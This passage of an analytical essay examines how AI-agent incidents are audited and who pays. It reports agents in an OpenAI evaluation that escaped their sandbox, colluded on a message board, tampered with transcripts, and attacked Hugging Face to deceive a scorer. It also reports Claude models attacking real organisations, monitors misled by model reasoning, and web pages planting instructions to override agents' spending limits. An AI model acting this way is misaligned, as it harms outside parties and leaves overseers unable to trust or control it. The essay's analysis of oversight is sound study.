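Human testimony about reasons has the same weakness. People misremember why they acted and make up better reasons afterwards, sometimes without noticing. So courts let the other side question a witness and compare her answers with documents and her earlier statements, and they punish her if she lies under oath. A broker who says he believed his client wanted the trade may have to explain why he told a colleague the opposite that morning.

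Some of this carries over to agents. Investigators can compare an agent's account with its logs, as in the table above, and ask it follow-up questions. But a witness in court can draw on her own memories of what she did, while a model questioned in a new session has only the information about the event that investigators give it. It also has no reputation or liberty to lose. The wording of a question can also change its answer. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* reports that a model's descriptions of its own state shifted when researchers changed how they framed a situation but kept the model's functional state fixed. *From Plausible to Actionable* adds that models may give misleading reasons because they tend to give answers that please the person asking. An engineer who demands to know why the agent broke the rules is likely to get a list of broken rules, an answer lawyers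 would discount because the question was leading.

Investigators can rerun an AI agent, which no cross-examiner can do with a witness. They can copy the test environment, with the same instructions, files and token, and change one fact at a time. Suppose the agent deletes the volume in 60 of 100 runs when nothing marks it as live storage, but in only 2 of 100 when a label does. That would be good evidence that the missing label mattered, whatever the agent wrote about it. Mayne and colleagues applied the same principle by testing each explanation against what the model did when the facts changed.

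Reruns are also limited because the same model can respond differently to identical input. A hundred runs can show a tendency, but they can't establish the cause of one particular deletion. A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. In one OpenAI evaluation, six models wrote that they might be under evaluation in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in the sessions the company analysed from real use of its coding agent, Codex. An agent might therefore act more carefully in a reconstruction that looks artificial than it did when it caused the damage.

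To attempt a rerun, investigators need the exact version of the model, the full text it received, its settings and the replies from every tool it called. Those records are more useful for this purpose than any confession. In the PocketOS incident, they would probably be spread among PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway, and PocketOS might need a court order to obtain the other companies' records.

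## The Hugging Face intrusion and the volume of records to audit

PocketOS had to investigate a nine-second deletion by one agent. Three months later, OpenAI had to explain several days of activity by more than a thousand agents, whose transcripts were far too long for any team of people to read.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running AI agents through ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a closed test environment, and it had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its public products. Many of the agents began exchanging messages, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. About 95 per cent of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the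 rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Many had been given exercises with no permitted solution. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how an automated scorer would judge their answers, so that they could deceive it.

### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

Much of this account comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The plan was two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August to fill gaps in the data that they had noted in their drafts.

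Their two main sources were a copy of the agents' improvised message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning trace. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. A million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read. If the average transcript had only two million tokens, reading them all would take 130,000 hours, or a year's work for 65 people.

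The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents used roughly $400,000 of API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models), which OpenAI supplied free. METR takes no other payment for such work. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were hard to check. METR calls them "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI.

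The investigators could check their two sources against each other, as an auditor compares a mail gateway's log with an agent's. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, though many transcripts had pieces missing. They also found that agents had altered entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. As far as they could tell, these alterations were all small and obvious tests.

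The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the expectation alone gave the agents a reason to tamper with their records. This matters to anyone who plans to rely on audit.

### Who set the limits of the inquiry

OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the agents' first message boards, which appeared during training in May, and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had investigated the incident or what it planned to change.

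OpenAI also supplied the evidence. The first 285 or so transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, and OpenAI provided a broader set of nearly 1,200 only for the last visit. The investigators could request data and question staff, and they spoke to nine researchers in some depth. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not rerun the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

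Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. The private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from reasoning traces. OpenAI allowed 30, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers can see where something significant is missing. METR also says that it needs good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

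Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes criticism of both the short time and the narrow scope. The scope seems to me the more serious problem for anyone who wants to assign responsibility.

A court hearing a negligence claim would begin with what OpenAI knew and when, but the agreed questions left that out. Official accident investigators can often compel evidence, but METR could not. OpenAI's own report covers the earlier warnings, but METR did not see it before publication and did not check it.

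Anthropic later gave METR broader terms for investigating Anthropic's own incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended, includes transcripts from outside the incident dates, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. These terms are much better, but they still depend on the company's consent.

### What the agents knew about their permission

Each agent had instructions to solve its exercise using one specified flaw, with a warning that any other method would count as a failure. METR used AI classifiers to search samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew they were going beyond these instructions, and agents often wrote that they were. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". The investigators found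 no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task.

The samples were small and an unreliable model read them, but, as with PocketOS, the instructions alone show that the agents lacked actual authority. The traces mainly rule out the excuse that the agents had misunderstood.

The agents also set up a kind of authority among themselves, with some coordinating the work and giving others assignments. METR's analysis agents classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, and for 25 of them the reasons included an assignment or a division of labour. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the message board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first obeyed.

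To make such approvals more trustworthy, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. The signatures were a rudimentary provenance record. A valid one could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had authority to approve anything, because no person had given it any. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Under Anthropic's rules for Claude, all these messages would have counted only as information.

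No agent told a human what was happening. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. Some agents reported their concerns to the message board instead.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the prompt, which is the document that matters most to the question of authority. The public still cannot read the exact instructions and has to rely on METR's summary of them.

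### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day as METR's, shows that staff had seen parts of the problem weeks before the intrusion. On 26 May agents in training reached the internet in a way they were not supposed to, and around that time an internal team noticed both this and the message board. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. The staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using an internal software service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

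On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic made that service unavailable. The next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator powers over it. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again a day later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time or grasp the importance of the agents' communication.

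OpenAI's records contained the central fact by 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The company says that such behaviour did not fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. The advice of 27 June is easier to defend than the restart of 7 July, because by the restart staff knew that agents had taken over an internal system. More logging would not have changed either decision unless somebody had understood the entries and had the power to stop the tests.

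Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, first through AI-assisted detection, and reported it to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). After the disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Another internal alarm followed on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and said that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies identified the intruder by comparing their records.

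State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August that multiple red flags had preceded the intrusion. US Representative Greg Casar complained in a later letter that OpenAI had let evaluations continue after the alarms of June and July and had not answered key questions he sent on 10 August. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he was "not really sure" why an AI company would not monitor its agents' logs constantly, according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026).

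### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude entered the real systems of outside organisations. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had left the connection open.

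The review began on 23 July and identified all three incidents the next day, although the earliest dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, so neither could have sued before Anthropic told them.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its earlier search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that the wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

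Finding all four incidents is some evidence that the wider search works. But a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen, and Anthropic designed this one knowing what the incidents looked like. A company's own files also can't show everything its models do elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* recounts that in August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests.

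Anthropic also revised its reading of the transcripts. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed its targets were part of the exercise. It later found that Claude had tended to misread or disregard strong evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. The same difficulty arose with the PocketOS confession.

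One of the incidents was a mistake about authority. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was in bounds because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. The prompt had not specified which systems were in bounds. When researchers reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

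Reruns also weakened the most encouraging finding in the July account. An internal research model had stopped its attack after it identified the target as real, and Anthropic saw this as a reason for cautious optimism. When researchers restarted the model from that point many times, it stopped in only about 5.5 per cent of runs. An auditor who had read only the original transcript would have overestimated how likely the model was to stop.

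### How many transcripts an auditor must read

Anthropic could have saved effort by reading a random sample, but it would probably have found nothing. Suppose that *N* transcripts include *k* bad ones and an auditor reads *n* of them at random. Each bad transcript has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of staying out of the sample, so the chance of catching at least one is approximately:

P = 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

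For Anthropic's first review, *N* is 141,006 and *k* is 6. The fourth incident is not counted because it was outside that set. The table assumes that the auditor recognises a bad run when reading it.

| Transcripts read | Chance of finding at least one of the six bad runs | Chance of finding one particular bad run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 7.1% |
| 55,400 | 95% | 39% |
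| 134,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

A sample of 55,400 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the six runs, as the third row shows, but only about a 13 per cent chance of including at least one from each of the three incidents. Four of the six runs attacked the same company, so if the auditors found only one run, it would most likely be from that incident.

A clean sample also proves little. If an auditor reads 1,000 random transcripts and finds nothing wrong, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident, by the usual statistical rule, that the true rate of bad runs is below about 0.3 per cent. A set of this size could still contain about 420 bad runs.

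Random sampling works much better for common mistakes. If the office agent misjudges its authority in one email out of a hundred, a sample of 300 emails has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. A firm could use such samples to estimate how often its agent makes small mistakes, but would learn hardly anything about whether it has ever made a disastrous one.

*Risk-based sampling* concentrates on the records where serious harm is most likely. For the office agent, an auditor might read every email that gave prices to a new recipient and only a few of the routine replies. Anthropic did something similar when it began with tests that might have had internet access. This method depends on the auditor guessing correctly where the risk lies, and Anthropic's first list left out the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Adding a small random sample of the supposedly safe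 records is sensible because it can show that the guess was badly wrong, though it will usually miss a single rare case.

An automated reviewer can read every transcript, but its false alarms become a problem. If it flagged 1 per cent of the innocent transcripts in Anthropic's first set, it would produce about 1,410 false alarms. Even if it caught all six bad runs, only about one flagged transcript in 236 would be a real case. People would need about 700 hours to check the flagged transcripts at half an hour each. The same error rate among the 9.2 million transcripts in the later search would produce 92,000 false alarms.

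Closer analysis is expensive even when machines do it. METR used about $300 of credits per transcript. At that price, studying all 141,006 runs would cost about $43 million, although METR's transcripts were unusually long.

### When the auditor repeats the agent's mistake

A second automated reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20 per cent of violations. If their errors are independent, only 4 per cent of violations will get past both. If they always miss the same ones, the figure stays at 20 per cent. Likewise, an auditor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the agent it audits.

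METR had reason to worry about this because its analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It caught none of them lying but could not rule it out. It also found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-looking description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, treating approval of the change by fellow attackers on the message board as a form of permission.

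Anthropic measured a similar effect when it ran one of its monitors on the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 had published harmful software while claiming that it was in a simulation. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When researchers removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

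Removing the reasoning does not always work, though. In the case of Anthropic's internal research model, the same monitor raised the alarm only because the model's written reasoning identified the harm. The actions alone did not look suspicious enough. An auditor could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and send a case to a person if either run flags it, but this would produce more false alarms.

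Auditors can also use a model from another developer, which may have different blind spots. Hugging Face had to do this. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, commercial AI tools refused to analyse the intruder's code because they could not tell an attacker from a victim. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own servers to review more than 17,000 actions. METR faced similar restrictions until OpenAI lifted them. An outside auditor who wants to use a leading commercial model may therefore need its developer's permission, even when that developer is the company under investigation.

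### What changed, and who paid

OpenAI has tightened the network controls around its tests and extended its monitoring of reasoning traces to training runs and evaluations of its most capable models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying. The most serious alerts reach someone at any hour, and OpenAI expects teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within half an hour that an alert is false. This reverses the approach of 27 June, when the tests continued although nobody had shown they were safe.

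OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made this estimate itself, after it knew what to look for. Under the new rule, each false alarm can also interrupt legitimate research. If there are many false alarms, staff may start dismissing alerts too quickly.

None of this compensates Hugging Face. Delangue decided against suing, as TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI* reports. He instead asked OpenAI to release complete traces of its models' actions for other researchers to study, and to provide a large amount of computing power for building defences. The Next Web puts the computing request at $100 million. The reports by OpenAI and METR contain excerpts and summaries but no complete traces. OpenAI's report mentions no payment to anyone, though it would not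 necessarily disclose a private settlement.

If Hugging Face does not sue, a court may never decide whether OpenAI was careless to resume testing on 7 July, or what a company that tests such agents owes to outsiders. Hugging Face could at least make its demands in public and expect an answer. The agents also broke into a workspace that another organisation was renting from the cloud company Modal, and used it as a base for the attack. In its report, OpenAI does not name that organisation or say what harm the intrusion did to it.

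## Disputed card payments, where a record can decide who pays

A cardholder who finds a charge she never approved has an easier way to recover her loss than Hugging Face had. She reports it to her bank, which may refund her without a lawyer or a judge, because statutes and the card networks' contracts set in advance who pays, depending on what the payment records contain. These rules now also apply to some authority calls by AI agents, which have begun to shop with their users' cards.

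### What US law counts as an unauthorised payment

The credit card rules use concepts from agency law. Under the Truth in Lending Act and its implementing rule, Regulation Z, a charge is unauthorised if someone other than the cardholder made it without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. The cardholder then owes at most $50, and the card networks usually waive even that.

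Because apparent authority is enough to bind a cardholder, she can owe the full price of something she never wanted. If she lends her card to an assistant to buy stationery and he buys a suitcase, the shop may have reasonably believed he was allowed to. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) says this standard arguably covers an AI agent that exceeds its actual authority. A cardholder can also contest an agent's purchase under Regulation Z if she did not accept the goods or the seller did not deliver them as agreed. Goodwin expects the merchant to bear the loss in practice.

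The definition may not fit software. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the appeal court treated the shopping agent as a tool and its user as the person who had accessed Amazon's computers. If a court took the same view of a purchase, it could decide that the cardholder had used her own card, and that use can't be unauthorised. Regulators have not yet applied these definitions to AI agents, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, a company that handles disputes for merchants.

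The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E cover debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it had no *actual* authority and the consumer got no benefit. However, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave that person her card or login, unless she had already told the bank that the permission had ended. The official commentary applies this exception even when the person exceeds the authority she gave. The usual cap on her loss, up to $500 according to Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* (a reprint of an article by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine), therefore doesn't help her. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, another law firm's analysis, gives the example of an agent that is told to buy a replacement filter and buys the wrong one at double the price. Under Regulation E, the consumer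 probably authorised that payment.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form, governs business payment orders and wire transfers. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a code or a call to a known number. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss even if nobody authorised the payment. The customer can avoid the loss by proving that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who gained access through a source it controlled.

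If the office agent at the machine-parts firm pays a forged invoice using the code that the firm agreed with its bank, the bank needs a record that it checked the code, but it does not need to show what the firm had told the agent about invoices. The firm, meanwhile, could hardly prove that its own agent was an outsider. The record of the procedure therefore largely replaces the inquiry into authority, at the firm's expense. Without a valid procedure, general agency principles matter again. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) lists them among the grounds for attributing an agent's payment to its user.

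### How a chargeback moves the loss

A *chargeback* reverses a card payment through the banks that handled it. The *issuer* is the bank that gave the customer her card, and the *acquirer* is the bank that processes the merchant's card sales. Both have agreed to follow the rules of a card network such as Visa or Mastercard.

A dispute starts when the cardholder makes a claim and the issuer gives it a code, which determines what evidence is relevant. Visa's code 10.4 covers fraud in purchases made without the physical card, and 13.3 covers goods that do not match their description. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* points out that neither Visa nor Mastercard has a public code for a purchase that an authorised agent got wrong. The issuer can therefore code the same order as fraud or as a complaint about goods, depending on how the cardholder describes it.

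The issuer usually pays first. For a debit card, Regulation E normally gives the bank ten business days to investigate, or 45 days if it provisionally credits the customer's account. A credit card customer can withhold the disputed amount during the investigation. The issuer then recovers the money from the acquirer, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant can avoid the loss by producing enough evidence that the transaction was properly authorised and authenticated (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

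Merchants call this reply *representment*, and a merchant that misses the deadline loses automatically. If the issuer rejects the reply and neither bank concedes, the card network decides the dispute from the documents, without anyone questioning the cardholder under oath. The network's decision binds both banks.

A single record can sometimes settle most of a payment dispute in advance. With *3-D Secure*, the issuer checks a shopper's identity during an online purchase. If the check succeeds, the loss from a later fraud claim generally moves from the merchant to the issuer. The merchant only has to show that the check took place, not that the merchant was careful or that the customer wanted the goods.

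Agents often can't pass that check. The issuer may examine up to 150 pieces of data, including the device's location and the way the shopper types, and an agent running in a data centre looks suspicious on many of them. The issuer then asks for further proof, such as a code sent by text message, which the agent has no phone to receive. The networks instead use a *token*, a stand-in card number that can be tied to a registered agent. The payment processor Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* says that when the agent authenticates properly and the token is valid, the issuer generally carries the fraud risk. But no liability shift designed for agents exists yet, and the existing one covers fraud but not an agent's misreading of a request.

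A merchant without a token or a completed check has little other evidence to offer. Merchants usually defend themselves with the customer's device, internet address and browsing history, but when an agent places the order, the device data and address may belong to the company that runs the agent. Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 lets a merchant match such data against the customer's earlier undisputed orders, and Chargeflow warns that agent orders may not match. Visa is also testing a service that uses generative AI to write merchants' replies, according to FX News Group's *Visa introduces six new dispute resolution tools*, but those replies would still need a record of what the customer allowed.

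### Who signs what in Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 to supply that record. Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, where Mastercard and Visa chair the payments working group (DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance*). AP2 uses *mandates*, digitally signed permissions that state what an agent may buy and pay for. They work much like the grants in the email policy P-7.

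AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. In the mode where the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the items and the price. The user sees the checkout on a "trusted surface", a screen that must not depend on a language model, and signs a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate. Both mandates refer to the checkout by its hash, so a later change to the items or the price would be detectable.

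If the user will be absent, she signs *open* mandates beforehand, which set limits and name the digital key of the agent that may use them. When the agent later finds, say, a pair of shoes, it signs *closed* mandates for that purchase. The merchant must check the checkout against the limits it received. The user's wallet provider, and the card network if it takes part, must do the same for the payment. They must use ordinary code, not a language model, and refuse if a check fails.

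| Document | Signer, user present | Signer, user absent | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Merchant | Merchant | The merchant offered these goods at this price |
| Open mandates | Not needed | User | The user approved these limits for this agent |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | User | Agent | The signer accepted this particular checkout |
| Closed Payment Mandate | User | Agent | The signer approved payment for that checkout |

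The agent's signature shows only that the holder of the agent's key chose the shoes, not that the user wanted them. The open mandates show whether the shoes were within the user's limits. AP2 also forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, which should stop it from buying three pairs under one permission.

The user's signature has weaknesses too. The agent drafts the mandate from the conversation, and AP2 doesn't specify how the agent should work out what the user wants. If the agent writes "under $200" by mistake and she approves it with a fingerprint without reading it, the record will support the merchant. In some setups, those who check a mandate may rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own credential. The proof of her consent then depends on the company whose agent may have made the mistake.

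Limits also have to be precise enough for a program to check. AP2's earlier version 0.1 gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as close to the stage as possible for no more than $1,000. If three kinds of seats fit, the merchant can sell the cheapest or insist that the user come back and choose. When she chooses, she signs for specific seats, and the merchant no longer has to defend its reading of "close". Asking the user is sensible whenever it takes little effort, and it works here because the merchant can reach her before the sale.

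Mastercard and Google have developed a related record called Verifiable Intent, which links the cardholder's identity and instructions to the resulting purchase. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, presents the record as a way to resolve disputes quickly and fairly, but it contains no rule about who pays. AP2 likewise leaves others to decide how to handle disputes and how long anyone must keep the mandates.

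### What the card networks have decided

Visa's published rules go furthest. Visa released a framework for agent purchases on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, 2026). According to Chargeflow's summary of the 24 October edition, a company whose agents make payments must obtain the cardholder's consent, verify her identity and buy only within criteria she has set. Her instructions must have an expiry date, and an order confirmation must stay available for at least 120 days. Visa can remove a company from the programme.

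Rule 4.1.23.10 makes the cardholder responsible for what the agent's provider does, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", as quoted by TinyFish. This is hard to reconcile with the provider's duty to stay within the cardholder's criteria. If the agent ignores a limit, its provider has broken Visa's rules, but the cardholder is still responsible for the purchase. Visa has not explained how an issuer should apply the rule in a dispute, and disputes still follow the ordinary procedure.

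I doubt the rule can do as much as its wording suggests. Visa's rulebook binds the banks in its network, so an issuer that wanted to hold a customer to the rule would have to rely on its own agreement with her. And if the law treats a use of a credit card as unauthorised, no agreement can raise her liability above $50.

Mastercard's public transaction rules do not mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons. Mastercard handles agent payments through programmes such as Agent Pay, which ties tokens to registered agents. Disputes fall under rules written for human buyers. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, published a draft framework for agent payments on 1 September 2026. The framework would store what the consumer approved, but it does not cover disputes or liability.

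American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the terms on which the company will cover AI agents' mistakes on US credit cards. The agent must be registered and must have sent the company the customer's authenticated purchase intent. If the purchase deviates from that intent and the customer has tried to return the goods where possible, the company will cover the price and other reasonable charges. It may refuse claims based on subjective wishes such as "best" or "really nice". American Express announced the scheme in April 2026 as something it would offer "in the future".

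American Express can make this promise more easily than Visa because it is the issuer, network and acquirer, so it does not need thousands of banks to agree. Its terms also come closest to a rule that ties liability for losses to an agent's record. American Express has not yet published how it will treat merchants, so a shop that sold the wrong item cannot tell whether the company will absorb the cost or pass it on.

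OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched for some US subscribers on 13 November 2026, avoids most of these questions for now because the user makes the final authority call. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase, and approves it with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. The network then issues a token for the payment. The approval leaves a record of the user's decision.

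Under its terms, OpenAI does not decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it, Chargeflow reports. Users should later be able to approve purchases in advance within spending limits, categories or time periods (The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*). Once they can, disputes over how an agent interpreted its instructions will become more likely.

### A $180 pair of running shoes

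Suppose a user in the United States lets an agent buy running shoes for under $100, and the agent buys a pair for $180 with her credit card. She has not worn them and wants her money back.

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss | How settled is this? |
|---|---|---|
| She signed a mandate with a $100 limit | The issuer or the merchant | Her claim is strong, but the networks have not settled the split, and Visa's rule points to her |
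| She gave the limit only in the chat | She does in law, but the merchant may lose the chargeback | Unsettled |
| The shop advertised the shoes at $95 and charged $180 | The merchant | Largely settled |
| Someone else's web page misled the agent | As with the chat instruction, unless she signed a limit | Unsettled |
| She approved the $180 herself at checkout | She does, unless the shop accepts a return | Largely settled |

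A signed spending limit should have stopped the sale before any money moved, so somebody skipped a check. If the merchant received the limit, it could not reasonably believe that the agent was allowed to spend $180. The agent then lacked apparent authority, so the cardholder owes at most $50 and somebody else must cover at least $130. Under the card networks' zero-liability policies, she would usually owe nothing.

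But AP2 shares only the limits that each party needs, so the merchant may never have seen the price limit. In that case, the wallet provider or the network should have stopped the payment. Version 0.1 of AP2 treats the difference between the mandate and the basket as the key evidence for such a mistake, but leaves who pays to each network's contracts.

The chat instruction is just as clear about what she wanted, but only she and the agent's provider can see it. The merchant saw a valid card and an ordinary order. A court could well find apparent authority and leave her with the full $180. But if she reports the charge as fraud and the merchant has neither a completed identity check nor a record of her permission, the merchant may lose the chargeback, owe a fee, and perhaps not get the shoes back. The outcome would depend on the merchant's records and how she described the purchase, even though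 she did let the agent shop for her.

If she had used a debit card, she would probably have no claim against the bank under Regulation E. American Express's promised protection would not help either, because the company would have received no authenticated intent. She could return the shoes or complain to the agent's provider. Goodwin considers a dispute with the provider unresolved and expects it to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

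If a web page misled the agent, it matters whose page it was. A shop that advertises $95 and charges $180 has not delivered as agreed, and a saved copy of the page would nearly settle the dispute. A shop that hid instructions in its page to make agents ignore their limits could hardly claim it reasonably believed the agent had authority. If an unrelated review site hid those instructions, the user and the shop are both innocent, and no card network rule covers the case.

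A signed limit would protect her against the stranger because the checks compare numbers and don't depend on the agent's judgment. Without one, she would need to show what the agent read. TinyFish notes that dispute files have no place for the user's mandate, the agent's interpretation of it or the reasons for its choice. The page may have changed by the time anyone checks it, so the best evidence would be a provenance record held by the agent's provider.

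### What card payments have that other disputes lack

The system works because everyone in it joined beforehand. The cardholder has a contract with the issuer, the merchant has one with the acquirer, and both banks have accepted the network's rules. If a merchant refuses to pay, the acquirer can deduct the money from the merchant's next sales. Even with a perfect log, the buyer who received the office agent's price offer would have no such arrangement with the machine-parts firm.

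Visa can expel an agent's provider, but no card rule makes the provider pay for a chargeback. Unless a contract makes it liable, the provider therefore has the least to lose from misread instructions, even though it could do the most to prevent them. Goodwin expects large merchants to negotiate such contracts and smaller ones to lack the leverage.

The loss in a disputed payment is also easy to measure and rarely exceeds the price. Refunding $180 for unwanted shoes puts the user roughly where she was before. A refund would not have restored the bookings that PocketOS's customers could not find during the outage, and it cannot get a confidential document back from a newspaper. Someone would have to estimate those losses and decide which of them the agent caused.

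A third condition is that a solvent company stands behind each payment. The issuer funds the credit, and the acquirer covers the loss if the merchant has gone bankrupt. Merchants help fund this protection through fees on every card sale. FBT Gibbons contrasts this arrangement with x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay in *stablecoins*, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency. These payments settle at once, and nobody has a right to reverse them. Even if a signed $100 limit proved that the agent overspent, the user would have no bank to ask for the money.

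The card networks publish their rules and codes but not reasoned decisions in individual disputes, much as Landes and Posner's account of private judges would predict. A merchant therefore learns mainly from its own wins and losses. Chargeflow advises merchants to track agent orders separately and to improve their records for any code under which they keep losing.

The networks influence conduct through costs instead of published reasons. In the United States, Visa's monitoring programme applies to a merchant whose fraud reports and disputes reach 1.5 per cent of its settled sales without a physical card, if they also number at least 1,500 a month. A rough model shows how agents could push a merchant over that line. If agents place a share *a* of its orders, customers dispute a share *d* of those, and they dispute a share *b* of the rest, the overall rate is:

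r = a × d + (1 − a) × b

In an example from Chargeflow, agents place a fifth of a merchant's orders, and customers dispute 6 per cent of those orders and 0.6 per cent of the rest, which gives an overall dispute rate of 1.68 per cent. The numbers are invented, and no public source gives a real dispute rate for agent orders. A merchant's dispute count includes disputes that an agent caused through no fault of the merchant. A merchant near the limit therefore has a reason to refuse all orders from agents or to refund doubtful claims, regardless of who was right.

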